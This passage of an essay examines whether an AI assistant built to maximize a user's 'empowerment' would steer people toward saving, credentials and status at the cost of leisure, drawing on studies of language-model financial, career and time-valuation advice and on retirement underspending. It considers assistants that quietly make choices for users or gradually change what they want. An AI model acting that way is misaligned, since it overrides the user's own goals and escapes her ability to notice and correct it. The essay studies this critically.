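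The last step is easy to reject, since people in Utopia might still want friends or music, and neither is obviously a game. It is harder to reject the weaker conclusion that someone who has secured every option still needs something to do, and that the number of options doesn't determine what that should be. Until the machines arrive, the fable's lesson also holds, and people have good reason to store food for winter.

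### Is fun a form of empowerment?

Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* traces curiosity, the drive for status and even fun back to empowerment. It calls video games "empowerment superstimuli" because the player gets stronger, richer or more skilled in most popular genres. Cannell therefore doubts that an assistant maximizing someone's empowerment would eliminate fun, at least when it is enjoyed in moderation.

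Cannell supports the link between fun and learning with a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who ties beauty to compression. Schmidhuber treats fun as an internal reward for learning progress, which people make when they discover a pattern that lets them better predict or compress what they perceive. This explains why children lose interest in tic-tac-toe once they can always force a draw, but it is less helpful in explaining why someone still loves a record after thirty years.

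There is also some good evidence that people seek empowerment when they play. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analyzed how 29,493 people played Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Nobody pays them, and there is little to do except find out what they can make.

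Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of further elements it can produce. Combining life with clay makes "human," which leads to 83 others, while combining life with space makes "alien," which leads only to a UFO. Players tended to choose combinations likely to produce elements with high empowerment, and were more likely to keep playing after finding one. Making a new element, in itself, made them more likely to stop, perhaps because people like to stop after a success.

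Players seem to have relied on what they know about the world. In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a similar game and 98 played a version with scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The second group gave up after an average of 159 attempts, compared with 466 in the first, and showed no preference for empowering elements. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations, such as players setting their own goals, could fit the main data. When they compared only combinations that were equally successful, empowerment still predicted people's choices, but the effect was small.

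Cannell is probably right that gaining options is part of what makes some games fun, but this doesn't show that an assistant would protect the fun, for two reasons. Players of Little Alchemy 2 keep every element they make, so they never have to choose between keeping an option and using it. The elements are also worthless outside the game, so someone who spends an evening making "human" and "primordial soup" hasn't increased her options in life, which are the ones the assistant counts.

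The word "superstimulus" adds to Cannell's problem. A superstimulus triggers a drive more strongly than the thing the drive evolved for, as candy triggers our taste for sweetness more strongly than ripe fruit does. If video games are empowerment superstimuli, they make people feel that they are gaining power when they are gaining little. An assistant that maximizes actual power would then have a reason to limit how much people play them.

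Byrnes objects that Cannell's claim about fun is ambiguous. It could mean that people are born wanting empowerment and learn that fun helps them get it. Byrnes rejects this reading because people and animals do things for fun long before they could know that it will be useful. The claim could also mean that people are born wanting fun, because fun tended to give their ancestors more power and so more descendants. Byrnes accepts this reading. If that is right, people want fun as an end in itself, and an assistant that aims only to empower them has a different goal from theirs.

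Cannell replies that he mostly intends the second reading. Empowerment is too complex to calculate directly, so evolution gave people simpler drives that approximate it. That seems to concede Byrnes's point. People who use contraception want sex without wanting a child, even though evolution produced the desire because sex leads to children.

According to *Moritz Schlick's evolutionary game theory* (2023), Schlick's early work gives a biological account of play in which something that was once only a means becomes enjoyable in itself. One can therefore accept a fully evolutionary explanation of fun and still think that an assistant should value fun for its own sake.

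### Leisure as a waste of time

An assistant could spoil an afternoon of cards without forbidding it. *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment* (Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 1,310 people. In the first, 302 people said what they had done for Halloween and how much they had enjoyed it. Among those who had gone to a party, a bar or a haunted house, the people who regarded leisure as wasteful enjoyed themselves less. The difference was not significant among those who had mostly taken children trick-or-treating or handed out candy, which the researchers classed as more of a means to an end.

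Two experiments tested whether believing that leisure is wasteful causes people to enjoy it less. In one, 458 students read a made-up newspaper article and then watched a video of funny cats. Those who read that leisure was wasteful rated their enjoyment at 55 out of 100, and those who read that it was unproductive rated theirs at 54, compared with 64 for those who read about coffee makers. An article describing leisure as productive made no difference (63). In the other experiment, the article said that leisure was wasteful and that this was good for people, but enjoyment still fell, from 67 to 59.

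The first experiment's overall result only just reached statistical significance, and a cat video is a small part of anyone's leisure. But the direction of the effect is worrying for an assistant that keeps mentioning what else people could do with their time. Telling them how useful their hobbies are wouldn't easily make up for this, because the article praising leisure didn't help. If people come to enjoy their free time less, they will miss it less when they give it up, so the assistant might seem to have been right about what they wanted.

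This doesn't mean that an assistant should maximize leisure instead. Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, compared how 21,736 Americans had spent the previous day with how they rated their lives from 0 to 10. Ratings rose with free time up to about two hours, were highest between two and five hours, and fell after that. Free time explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings. It also may not have caused the differences, because depression could leave someone with both empty days and a low opinion of their life.

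Sharif and colleagues found that the effect of free time depended on how people spent it. Well-being rose with time spent with other people, and it did not decline with time spent in ways that most people consider productive. The researchers then asked roughly 4,000 people to imagine having either 3.5 or 7 free hours a day for six months, and spending those hours either productively or in ways that felt wasted. The table gives the participants' expected well-being on a seven-point scale.

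| | 3.5 free hours a day | 7 free hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| **Productive** | 6.08 | 6.20 |
| **Wasted** | 5.30 | 4.90 |

Sharif and colleagues used "productive" for any time that doesn't feel wasted, including time that feels fulfilling or worthwhile. Their list of productive activities includes hobbies, bowling, golf and sex. Much of what Schlick called play would qualify, although most of it adds little to anyone's options. The results are a reason to avoid long, empty, solitary days, not a reason for an assistant to fill people's spare hours with something useful. They also fit with the finding that people enjoy leisure less when they think of it as a waste.

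### Which leisure would survive

An empowerment-maximizing assistant would still leave people a fair amount of free time. It would protect sleep and breaks, because exhausted people can do less. Suppose the woman can earn a coin an hour but is too tired to continue after four hours. If an hour's rest in the middle of a six-hour afternoon would let her work for the other five, the assistant would recommend that hour, since she would earn five coins instead of four, but it would not recommend a second hour of rest.

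An empowerment-maximizing assistant would also encourage games that teach something, especially to beginners. Someone learning chess might improve her concentration or meet people at the club, while someone who has played at the same level for twenty years has little left to gain. The assistant would encourage a lawyer to play golf if her clients play it, and would favor spending time with people who offer help, information or introductions.

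The assistant would reduce the time people spend rereading a favorite novel, sitting on the porch once rested, and playing a game for the hundredth time with the same friend. Some of these cuts would help people. Almost half of the people in the time-use survey had more than five free hours on the day they described, and some of them might well have been happier taking an evening class. But the assistant would apply the same reasoning to time with friends, and Sharif and colleagues found no point at which more of that became worse. It would support the woman's card game if she was too tired for odd jobs, or if the neighbor was likely to find her some.

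## Would assistants steer people toward wealth, credentials and status?

An empowerment-maximizing assistant ranks a neighbor who can find the woman odd jobs above one who can only play cards. Over many such decisions, it would push her toward whatever gives her the most options, which for most people means money, qualifications and a good reputation.

Wealth, credentials and status score well because people can use each of them in many ways. The coins have already shown this for money. For credentials, suppose the woman can work in any of four occupations and a nursing license would open four more. The license would raise her choice of occupation from 2 bits to 3. Unlike a coin, it is still hers after she uses it, so the assistant has no reason to tell her to save it, though it may well tell her to get another.

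Status affects a person's empowerment by changing how other people respond to them. If a publisher never answers unknown writers, an unknown writer gets the same result whether or not they write to it, so the choice gives them 0 bits of empowerment. A famous writer who can get a meeting by asking for one has 1 bit, because asking and not asking lead to different results. Fame can also remove options, since a celebrity can't sit unnoticed in a café, and raising one person's rank may lower someone else's. But for a person of ordinary standing, a little more status usually increases empowerment.

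Wealth, credentials and status are also easy to measure. Software can read a bank balance, a diploma or a job title, but nobody keeps a record of how close two friends are. An assistant that learns about the woman's life from her records will therefore miss much of what she can affect. This is a second reason to expect it to steer her toward wealth and credentials, and it could apply to assistants with other objectives too.

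### Advice, delegated choices and changed wants

An assistant could act on this tilt in three ways. It could advise the woman to take the degree. It could make choices on her behalf, such as moving whatever is left in her account each month into savings. Or it could gradually change what she wants, so that after some years she would pick the degree without advice.

She can ignore advice, and she can reverse a transfer if she notices it. A change in what she wants is much harder to resist, because once it has happened she no longer objects to it. If a researcher asked, she would say she was happy with her assistant.

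*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against such steering. Participants judged AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made much the same donations to charity whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. However, people may already have firm views about charity, while someone who asks an AI which career to choose is probably undecided.

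*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Advice to build up options would rarely be badly justified, because "you will have more choices later" is easy to understand and often true.

These experiments concern what people do after talking to an AI about a particular decision. They can't show whether years of such conversations would change what people want.

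### Rawls's all-purpose goods

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar list of goods in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it, their talents or what they valued in life. They couldn't ask for concert halls or monasteries, because they wouldn't know whether they wanted them. Rawls argued they would still want "primary goods," which are useful whatever else a person wants. These include liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect.

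The case for empowerment starts from the same ignorance and, by way of instrumental convergence, arrives at much the same goods.

Two critics objected in 1973 that the list of primary goods is not neutral. Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls on Justice*, pointed out that these goods are more useful to someone with an individual plan to carry out than to someone who thinks that people can live well only in a particular kind of society. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, gave the example of a socialist who finds the good life in fulfilling work and thinks that wealth beyond a modest amount harms people.

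Rawls had already replied in part in the book that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), he added that no set of rules can suit every way of life equally well. Fair rules leave people free to join others who share their ideals, even if some ideals attract fewer followers than they would under other rules.

How well the first reply works for an assistant depends on how the assistant steers the woman. She can turn down advice to earn more. If the assistant makes the choice for her, she can refuse only if she finds out, and if it has changed what she wants, she won't think of refusing. Rawls was also thinking of shares that a society's institutions distribute, while an assistant's plan for making her richer may require her to give up her evenings.

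The second reply is an even weaker defense of the assistant. A society has to choose one set of rules for millions of people who disagree, so it can't fit the rules to each of them, but an assistant works for one person and could ask her what she wants.

Rawls also used primary goods to judge whether people have fair shares, and left it to them to decide what to do with those shares. Nothing in his theory counts against the woman spending all of hers on concerts, but each ticket would lower an empowerment-maximizing assistant's score.

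### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

Nobody trained today's AI advisers to maximize empowerment, so their recommendations can't show what that objective would do. They are still relevant because a company that built an empowerment-maximizing assistant would probably start from a language model with the same tendencies.

The most detailed study is by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. They removed answers that were too vague or seemed AI-written, which left 952 respondents.

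Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people who follow the advice of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, every year of their adult lives. Each simulated person starts work at 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90. Every year, the program picks a message from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turns the answer into dollar amounts. The program then randomly draws that year's employment, pay and investment outcomes.

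In one of their examples, which is close to the subject of accumulation bias, a simulated 26-year-old with $24,380 in savings asks how to go out more without sacrificing those savings, and admits to a "struggle to justify spending." GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, automatic investments of perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay, and a separate account labeled "FUN" that receives $300 to $600 a month, which the person must spend or save for a bigger experience. The advice comes to saving $17,845 that year, or about 29% of take-home pay. That is a lot of saving for someone who asked for help with spending, but GPT-5.2 does treat fun as a goal. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have no reason to suggest the "FUN" account.

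Many people would be better off following the advice. In every age group, more than 20% of the survey's respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30, and their savings typically exceeded $1 million by retirement. The advice also moved people out of individual stocks and into diversified funds, as textbooks recommend.

The problem is with GPT-5.2's advice on spending savings. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less. In a standard economic model of saving over a lifetime, almost nobody withdraws so little. When people lost their jobs, recommended spending also fell by about half, roughly in line with their income, even though they had large savings. In the economic model, people draw on their savings and their spending barely falls. Most advisers recommend an emergency fund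 for events like unemployment, so it is odd to leave the fund almost untouched when someone loses their job.

Choukhmane and colleagues also estimated how patient a person would have to be to choose the recommended savings and investments unprompted. They arrived at a discount factor of 1.034 a year. A factor above one gives future enjoyment more weight than present enjoyment. The last column of the table illustrates what each estimate implies over thirty years and is not part of the published results.

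| Who wrote the request | Model | Yearly discount factor | Weight on enjoyment 30 years away (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey respondents** | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 2.7 |
| **Survey respondents** | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 2.6 |
| **Survey respondents** | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 4.8 |
| **Researchers** | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 0.7 |

Few people would say a dinner at 60 matters almost three times as much as one at 30. A wish to leave money to heirs, which the economic model omits, could explain some of the saving, but respondents rarely mentioned inheritance. GPT-5.2 may instead set its targets high because people tend to fall short of them. If so, the advice may suit people who follow it only partly but be too strict for those who follow it exactly.

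For the last row, the researchers wrote a more structured request themselves. They included the person's full financial position and assumptions about investment returns, taxes and Social Security, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. The implied patience fell to a normal level. Retirees spent more of their savings, and people who lost their jobs cut back less.

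All of this describes what would happen to people who did as GPT-5.2 advised, and Choukhmane and colleagues did not test whether anyone does.

### Are language models patient?

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured the patience of 16 models by having them choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of one month to five years. The models' choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 rates were 7.5% or lower.

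These rates don't indicate unusual patience or impatience. Someone who can earn 5% on their money should take $100 today over $103 next year, however patient they are. The models may have been doing this arithmetic, in which case we would learn little from their answers about how they would weigh a trip at age 40 against one at 70.

In most comparisons, the models have been more patient than people. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models what amount in one year, or in ten, would be as attractive as $100 now. The models' typical answers were $100 to $110 for one year and $150 to $310 for ten. The medians for the whole dataset, which came mostly from people in 53 countries, were $200 for one year and $1,000 for ten.

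Erdem and Ashok also report that four of the models had discount factors above one, which would match the result for GPT-5.2, but this seems to be a mistake. They calculate the yearly factor as (X/Y)^(1/9), where X is the answer for one year and Y the answer for ten. With the answers in their table, the factor can't be higher than about 0.97.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that the models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of human participants. By the usual formula, these rates imply that the people valued a payment at half its size when it was about eleven weeks away, and the models did so when it was eight to twenty months away.

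A model can appear patient because it has misunderstood the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some versions the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the first offer would come in time. The model still chose the second about half the time. The best commercial models made this mistake in at most 5% of cases.

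Other evidence suggests that models are impatient or have no stable preference at all. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 discounted the future more steeply than people did. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested made choices that followed no orderly pattern as delays and rewards changed. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model said it had no preference of its own and had copied typical human impatience from economic research.

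This account may explain why the studies disagree, although a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. A question about money now or later can mean "what would people choose?" or "what should this person choose?", and a model that draws on the research could give an impatient answer to the first and a patient answer to the second. People who ask for financial advice are asking the second question, and the evidence of excessive patience is strongest for that question.

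### Selling someone else's afternoon

Some of these studies concern the second route, in which an assistant makes the choice itself. Cedro and colleagues told six models to manage a user's appointments. The user had just arrived for an appointment, had no other plans that day, and was offered a partial refund for waiting. The model had to accept or decline the offer.

Gemini 2.0 Flash would make the user wait an hour for €0.20, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would do so only for €11.09. Gemini and Llama 3.3 would accept waits as long as five hours for about €1. But the same models often turned down money that came with no wait, apparently because the offer looked suspicious. Small changes in wording also shifted the prices. When the user made the request in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49, and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. These models are now old, and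 their answers look more like confused reasoning than a consistent preference for money.

Newer models show a clearer pattern. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave five of them a similar choice and varied the user's country among 193. All five set the highest average price for an hour in Europe. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged $6.60 in Europe and $2.30 in Africa. Average income accounted for more than 80% of the differences between countries in two of the models, and for about 25% to 40% in the other three. Survey measures of how patient people are in each country accounted for less than 30% in every model.

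So in at least two of the models, an hour's value depends largely on what people earn. Economists often value time the same way, because someone could have worked during an hour spent waiting. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would go further. If the woman had no work available that afternoon and wasn't tired, her free hours would add nothing to her score, so the assistant would sell all of them for a cent. It would do the same with a retired person's afternoons every day.

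### What to study and where to work

Studies of career and education advice also find consistent leanings, though not always toward keeping options open. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) examined how three models respond to everyday dilemmas. All three put "Exploration & Growth" above "Benevolence & Connection," which came last, and growth became more prominent in career dilemmas.

This is the closest these studies come to finding the bias that the empowerment objective would produce, because an assistant that counts options would also tend to favor a promotion over time with a sick aunt. But exploring is different from accumulating, since a year of travel, for example, uses up savings.

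Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found a narrower preference, for AI. They asked 11 models for their top five recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list of subjects to study included it, as did 61% of the career lists.

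The models' preference for AI might be justified, so Trabelsi and colleagues also compared the models' salary estimates with official US wage records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to one in AI raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference in pay between the matched jobs was under 3%.

Errors like these would matter a great deal for an empowerment-maximizing assistant, because it has to predict what each degree will let someone do. If it took its salary estimates from one of these models, it would send people into AI when another field would have given them more options, which would be bad advice even for someone who wanted only options.

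*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asked three small open models to recommend master's programs to fictional students of 40 nationalities, and 52% to 80% of the recommendations were in the US or the UK. It distinguishes "prestige-seeking" advice, which favors famous universities whatever the student's constraints, from advice that keeps to universities within the student's reach. An empowerment-maximizing assistant should avoid recommending universities that a student can't get into or afford, because they add nothing to her options. But among the universities she could attend, it would probably still choose the most famous one, even if she would be happier near her family.

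### Why current advice leans toward saving

If nobody trained these models to build up people's options, the excessive saving that Choukhmane and colleagues found most likely comes from conventional financial wisdom. Financial advisers have recommended withdrawing about 4% a year in retirement since the 1990s, and the training text of any language model must contain that rule many times. Also, 31% of GPT-5.2's recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, which would be surprising if it were calculating each person's options. It raised emergency funds and similar topics in 84% of its answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned them.

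Caution could also play a part, since advisers are blamed when a client runs out of money but rarely when a client dies rich. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which patients with access to a chatbot said they were less likely to follow medical advice, and it attributes the direction of such effects to defensive guardrails from the chatbot's training. Any such caution in financial advice would mostly concern spending, though, because a generally timid adviser would keep people out of the stock market, and GPT-5.2 recommended putting about 65% of savings into stocks on average.

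A third explanation is that the models have too little information about the person. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that bias fell almost threefold when descriptions of students used concrete measures instead of vague phrases. But missing figures explain little of the excessive saving. When Choukhmane and colleagues added each person's full finances to the respondents' own messages and asked for exact amounts, the share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only from 98% to 92%.

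The structured request changed the advice much more, and it differed mainly in specifying what kind of planning GPT-5.2 should do. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues told models which interest rate the user wanted applied, nearly all the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Current models seem to give conventional advice when people don't say what they want, and to change it when they do.

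If the woman told an assistant that maximized empowerment that she wanted to go to Patagonia this year, its advice would change only if the news changed its prediction of what she would do.

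## What does underspending in retirement show?

Retirement is the clearest case in which saving should give way to spending. Most people who save for forty years do so to have something to live on once they stop earning, and they have a limited number of years to use it. The life-cycle hypothesis, economists' standard account of saving, predicts that they will draw down their savings gradually to keep their spending about level.

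Many retirees don't spend down their savings, and this was true long before people could get advice from AI. If they are keeping more than they need for their own goals, an empowerment-maximizing assistant would strengthen a habit that already does them some harm. But they may have good reasons to keep the money, and then some of what looks like accumulation bias is just prudence.

### How slowly savings shrink

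Most of the US evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed a national sample of people over 50 every two years since 1992. Poterba, Venti and Wise (2011) used it in *The Composition and Drawdown of Wealth in Retirement* to follow households from one interview to the next. According to NBER's summary, *The Draw-Down of Retirement Savings* (2012), financial assets tended to hold steady or rise slightly while a household stayed intact, and dropped sharply when a spouse died or a couple divorced. *The Drawdown of Personal Retirement Assets*, by the same economists, found that households aged 60 to 69 withdrew only about 2% of their retirement accounts a year, less than the accounts earned.

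Part of this stability comes from changes in who is in the sample. Poorer people tend to die earlier, so the surviving sample looks richer over time even if nobody saves anything. In 1998, median financial assets were $57,579 for couples who took part in both 1996 and 1998, but $63,605 for couples who took part in both 1998 and 2000. The second figure is higher because it leaves out couples who lost a spouse or split up between 1998 and 2000, and those couples had less money.

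Bavafa, Mukherjee and Welch (2025), in *Asset decumulation in retirement*, avoided this problem by following only people who lived at least 12 years past 65. By then, the median person still had 68% of their wealth outside housing, with 71% for the richest quarter and 55% for the second-poorest. The poorest quarter started with about $3,000 on average, so they had almost nothing to spend. Some people's savings collapsed, which the medians don't show. Averaging wealth on a logarithmic scale gives these collapses more weight, and by that measure wealth fell by 54% in the richest quarter and 95% in the second-poorest.

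The newest figures come from *Asset Decumulation Over Retirement and the Role of Guaranteed Income Streams* (2026), a study by the nonprofit Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI) that followed retirees for about twenty years, and from EBRI's later summary of it. The table uses the wealth bands from BenefitsPRO's *Guaranteed income streams can help retirees preserve assets* (2026).

| Savings at the start of retirement, excluding housing | Change in the median after about 20 years | Share with as much as they started with, or more | Share with less than half left |
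|---|---|---|---|
| **Under $200,000** | −43% | 33% | 54% |
| **$200,000 to $499,000** | −30% | 43% | 40% |
| **$500,000 or more** | −42% | 31% | 43% |

Retirees vary widely in how much of their assets they spend. In every band, about a third or more of households had at least as much in their mid-80s as when they stopped work, while at least two in five had spent more than half of what they started with.

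A household that still has its savings could have spent more, but these figures don't show how much more would have been safe. In *Spending in Retirement*, Browning, Guo and colleagues (2016) tried to calculate this for 835 retirees who were 65 to 70 in 2000. For each of several mixes of stocks, bonds and annuities, they ran 3,000 simulations of 30 years of returns and looked for the yearly spending that never exhausted the money. They compared this safe amount with what the retirees spent. In a more cautious version, they set aside 40% of savings for medical bills, a very long life or heirs.

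| Retirees, by financial assets | Average financial assets in 2000 | Share of the safe amount left unspent | Share left unspent with 40% of savings set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Middle fifth** | $28,071 | 7–9% | 6–8% |
| **Second-richest fifth** | $120,034 | 17–25% | 17–21% |
| **Richest fifth** | $666,152 | 39–54% | 37–47% |

Locking away 40% of people's savings makes so little difference because much of the gap comes from income. The richest fifth received an average of $66,812 a year and spent $43,325, so they could have spent over $23,000 more without touching their savings. Some of that difference is probably tax, since Browning and colleagues don't list income tax among the things people spent money on. The true gap is likely to be smaller than the table shows, although tax could hardly account for all of it.

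Underspending on this scale is mostly limited to better-off retirees. The median household aged 65 to 69 had only $52,000 in financial assets in 2008. In a 2024 survey described in InsuranceNewsNet's *EBRI study uncovers concerning trends in retirement spending*, 31% of retirees said they were spending more than they could afford, up from 17% in 2020. Advice to hold on to savings would suit many of these retirees.

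### Good reasons to hold on

A retiree doesn't know how long her money has to last. Suppose a woman retires with $300,000, earns no interest, and will live another 20 years on average but possibly 30. To be safe, she spends $10,000 a year. If she dies after 20 years, she leaves $100,000 that she had kept as insurance against living another ten. Anyone looking at her estate might wrongly conclude that she had denied herself things for no reason.

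Medical care adds a larger risk. Poterba and colleagues cite estimates that 35% to 50% of Americans who reach 65 will spend some time in a nursing home, and that 10% to 20% will spend more than five years in one. At the average cost they give, $6,000 a month, five years would cost $360,000. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, covers almost none of this kind of care, according to VoxEU's *Life expectancy, medical expenses and old age saving*. Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, pays for nursing homes only after residents have spent most of their own money.

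De Nardi, French and Jones (2010), in *Why do the Elderly Save?*, tested how much of the pattern such risks can explain. They modeled single retirees who face uncertain medical bills and lifespans and may want to leave a bequest, then fitted the model to survey data on older Americans. For many of these people, the risk of a long life with expensive care was a more important reason to save than leaving a bequest. According to Poterba and colleagues, the best plan in the model is to hold a fairly constant reserve through much of retirement.

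For other people, the wish to leave money matters more. A later paper by De Nardi, French and colleagues, *Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?*, reports that the savings of single retirees tend to fall with age while those of couples tend to rise. Medical costs are an important reason that middle-income singles save, while bequests matter for couples and high-income singles. The two motives are hard to separate because the same money serves both. If a widow never needs her reserve for a nursing home, it goes to her children, and she may have been content with either outcome.

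These explanations account for much of the slow spending, but probably not all of it. *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings* (Blanchett and Finke, 2025) cites research on retirees in Iceland, who have comprehensive public health care and still avoid drawing on their savings. The 40% reserve in the Browning study was also meant to cover medical costs and bequests, yet a large gap remained for the richest fifth.

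Retirees give mixed accounts of their own spending. *How to Overcome Spending Anxiety in Retirement* (2026), an article by the investment firm Charles Schwab, cites a recent EBRI survey in which more than three in four retirees agreed they could afford to spend freely. Nearly half said they still underspent because they were afraid of running out of money. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem, because Bavafa and colleagues found that people who could answer basic questions about interest, inflation and risk spent their savings more slowly than those who couldn't. Either this caution is wiser than it looks, or the skills that help people save also make it harder for them to stop saving.

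*Managing Retirement Spending Strategies* suggests instead that some retirees underspend because they have nothing in particular to spend the money on. It finds that fear, low savings and poor financial knowledge don't fully explain why retirees rely on simple withdrawal rules, and proposes that they may need new goals. An assistant that avoids asking about goals would have difficulty helping them find new ones.

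An empowerment-maximizing assistant would rightly keep a reserve for a widow who might need a nursing home. But it would keep a similar reserve for a man with generous care insurance and no heirs, as long as he could find some use for the money within the assistant's planning horizon.

The assistant would also do less than one might expect for people who want to leave a bequest. Suppose a 70-year-old wants to give her daughter $50,000 toward a first house. The gift would immediately lower the mother's score, so the assistant would favor leaving the money in her will. By the time she inherits it, the daughter might be 55 and not need it.

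### Spending a pension and keeping the savings

In InsuranceNewsNet's *Panel debates how to best give retirement clients 'a license to spend'*, the economist Michael Finke recalls that his mother, Mary, lived on a pension and drove a practical Volkswagen station wagon. When the company bought the car back after its emissions scandal, Finke urged her to get the Mercedes she had always wanted. She refused because it would have meant spending more than her pension paid. Finke wondered what she would have done if she had used some of her savings to buy a guaranteed income.

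Blanchett and Finke looked for the same behavior in 2,500 households with at least $100,000 in financial assets. They estimated how much of each kind of resource people spent at each age. Retirees spent about 80% of their lifetime income but only about half of their wages and investment income. Lifetime income here means Social Security, pensions and annuities (contracts that pay a regular income for life in exchange for a lump sum). Married couples aged 65 withdrew about 2% of their savings a year, compared with the conventional 4%.

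Some of this difference makes sense. The woman with $300,000 could spend only $10,000 a year because she had to plan for 30 years. An insurer with thousands of customers can plan for the average of 20 years, so before costs it could pay each of them $15,000 a year for life. The money left by customers who die early supports those who live long. With that income, she could spend 50% more without any risk of running out.

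But how people think about the money also seems to matter. Blanchett and Finke cite an experiment in which the share of people preferring an annuity rose from 21% to 72% when the researchers described the purpose of retirement savings as income instead of accumulated wealth. This should worry anyone designing an assistant that scores people on what they could still do with their money, since that is very close to the description that made fewer people prefer the annuity.

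Blanchett and Finke also found that spending from retirement accounts rose after the age when US law requires withdrawals. People may come to treat a regular withdrawal as income, even though the law doesn't require them to spend it.

Companies that sell annuities have an interest in these findings. The paper comes from the Retirement Income Institute. InvestmentNews' *After Rolling Stones tour, annuity group turns to research* (2020) reports that a nonprofit backed by the annuity industry set up the institute. *LIMRA/LOMA targets consumers with Alliance for Lifetime Income merger* (Hilton, 2025) lists the insurer Prudential among the nonprofit's members, and Blanchett works for Prudential's investment business. The low withdrawal rate is still credible, because Poterba and colleagues found about the same rate in work supported by US government agencies.

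The claim that annuities would make people spend much more is less secure. Blanchett and Finke estimate that married couples could roughly double their spending from savings by converting those savings into lifetime income. That calculation assumes people would spend 80% of the new income, as they do with the income they already have. Their estimates also leave out health and education, which could affect both a household's pension and its spending.

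Evidence is mixed on whether a secure income makes retirees more willing to spend their savings. Among retirees with few assets in the EBRI study, median savings fell by 89% for those without a pension but by only 29% for those with one. Blanchett and Finke report the opposite pattern for withdrawals. Among couples aged 65 to 69 with $100,000 to $500,000, those with more than $50,000 a year in lifetime income withdrew 6.0% of their retirement accounts, compared with 2.7% for those with $25,000 to $35,000. The studies cover different people, and the EBRI result is strongest among households too poor to appear in the other study. Pensions probably protect poor households from having to use up their savings and make richer ones feel free to spend theirs.

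Suppose the woman in the coin model trades her seven coins for an income of one coin at the start of every period for the rest of her life. After seven periods, she can have anywhere from zero to seven coins, which gives the same 3 bits as before. If she spends the first coin on a concert, the next one replaces it, and she again has 3 bits. Saving the coin wouldn't raise her score, because she can attend only one concert per period and her income already pays for it.

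So an assistant that discourages her from spending seven coins in a purse would not object to her spending the same coins as an income. Like Finke's mother, it would treat the two differently. If it expected her to keep going to concerts, it would recommend the annuity, because her score would stay at 3 bits instead of falling with every ticket. In a fuller model it might hesitate to recommend one, since someone who has bought an annuity can no longer pay for a new roof or a long trip all at once.

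### An adviser paid on what remains

Many financial advisers charge a percentage of the money they manage, so they earn more when their clients spend less. Browning and colleagues warn that such planners face "a clear potential agency conflict" if they stoke fears of running out of money among clients who are in little danger of it. An agency conflict arises when someone hired to act for another person gains by doing something else. Their study didn't test whether planners act on this incentive.

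The size of the incentive depends on what the client wants to do. Suppose a retiree has $1 million and pays 1% a year, so the adviser earns $10,000. If she moves $400,000 into an annuity or a house, the fee falls to $6,000, and an adviser who suggested the move would give up $4,000 every year. (An adviser who earns a commission on the annuity has the opposite incentive.)

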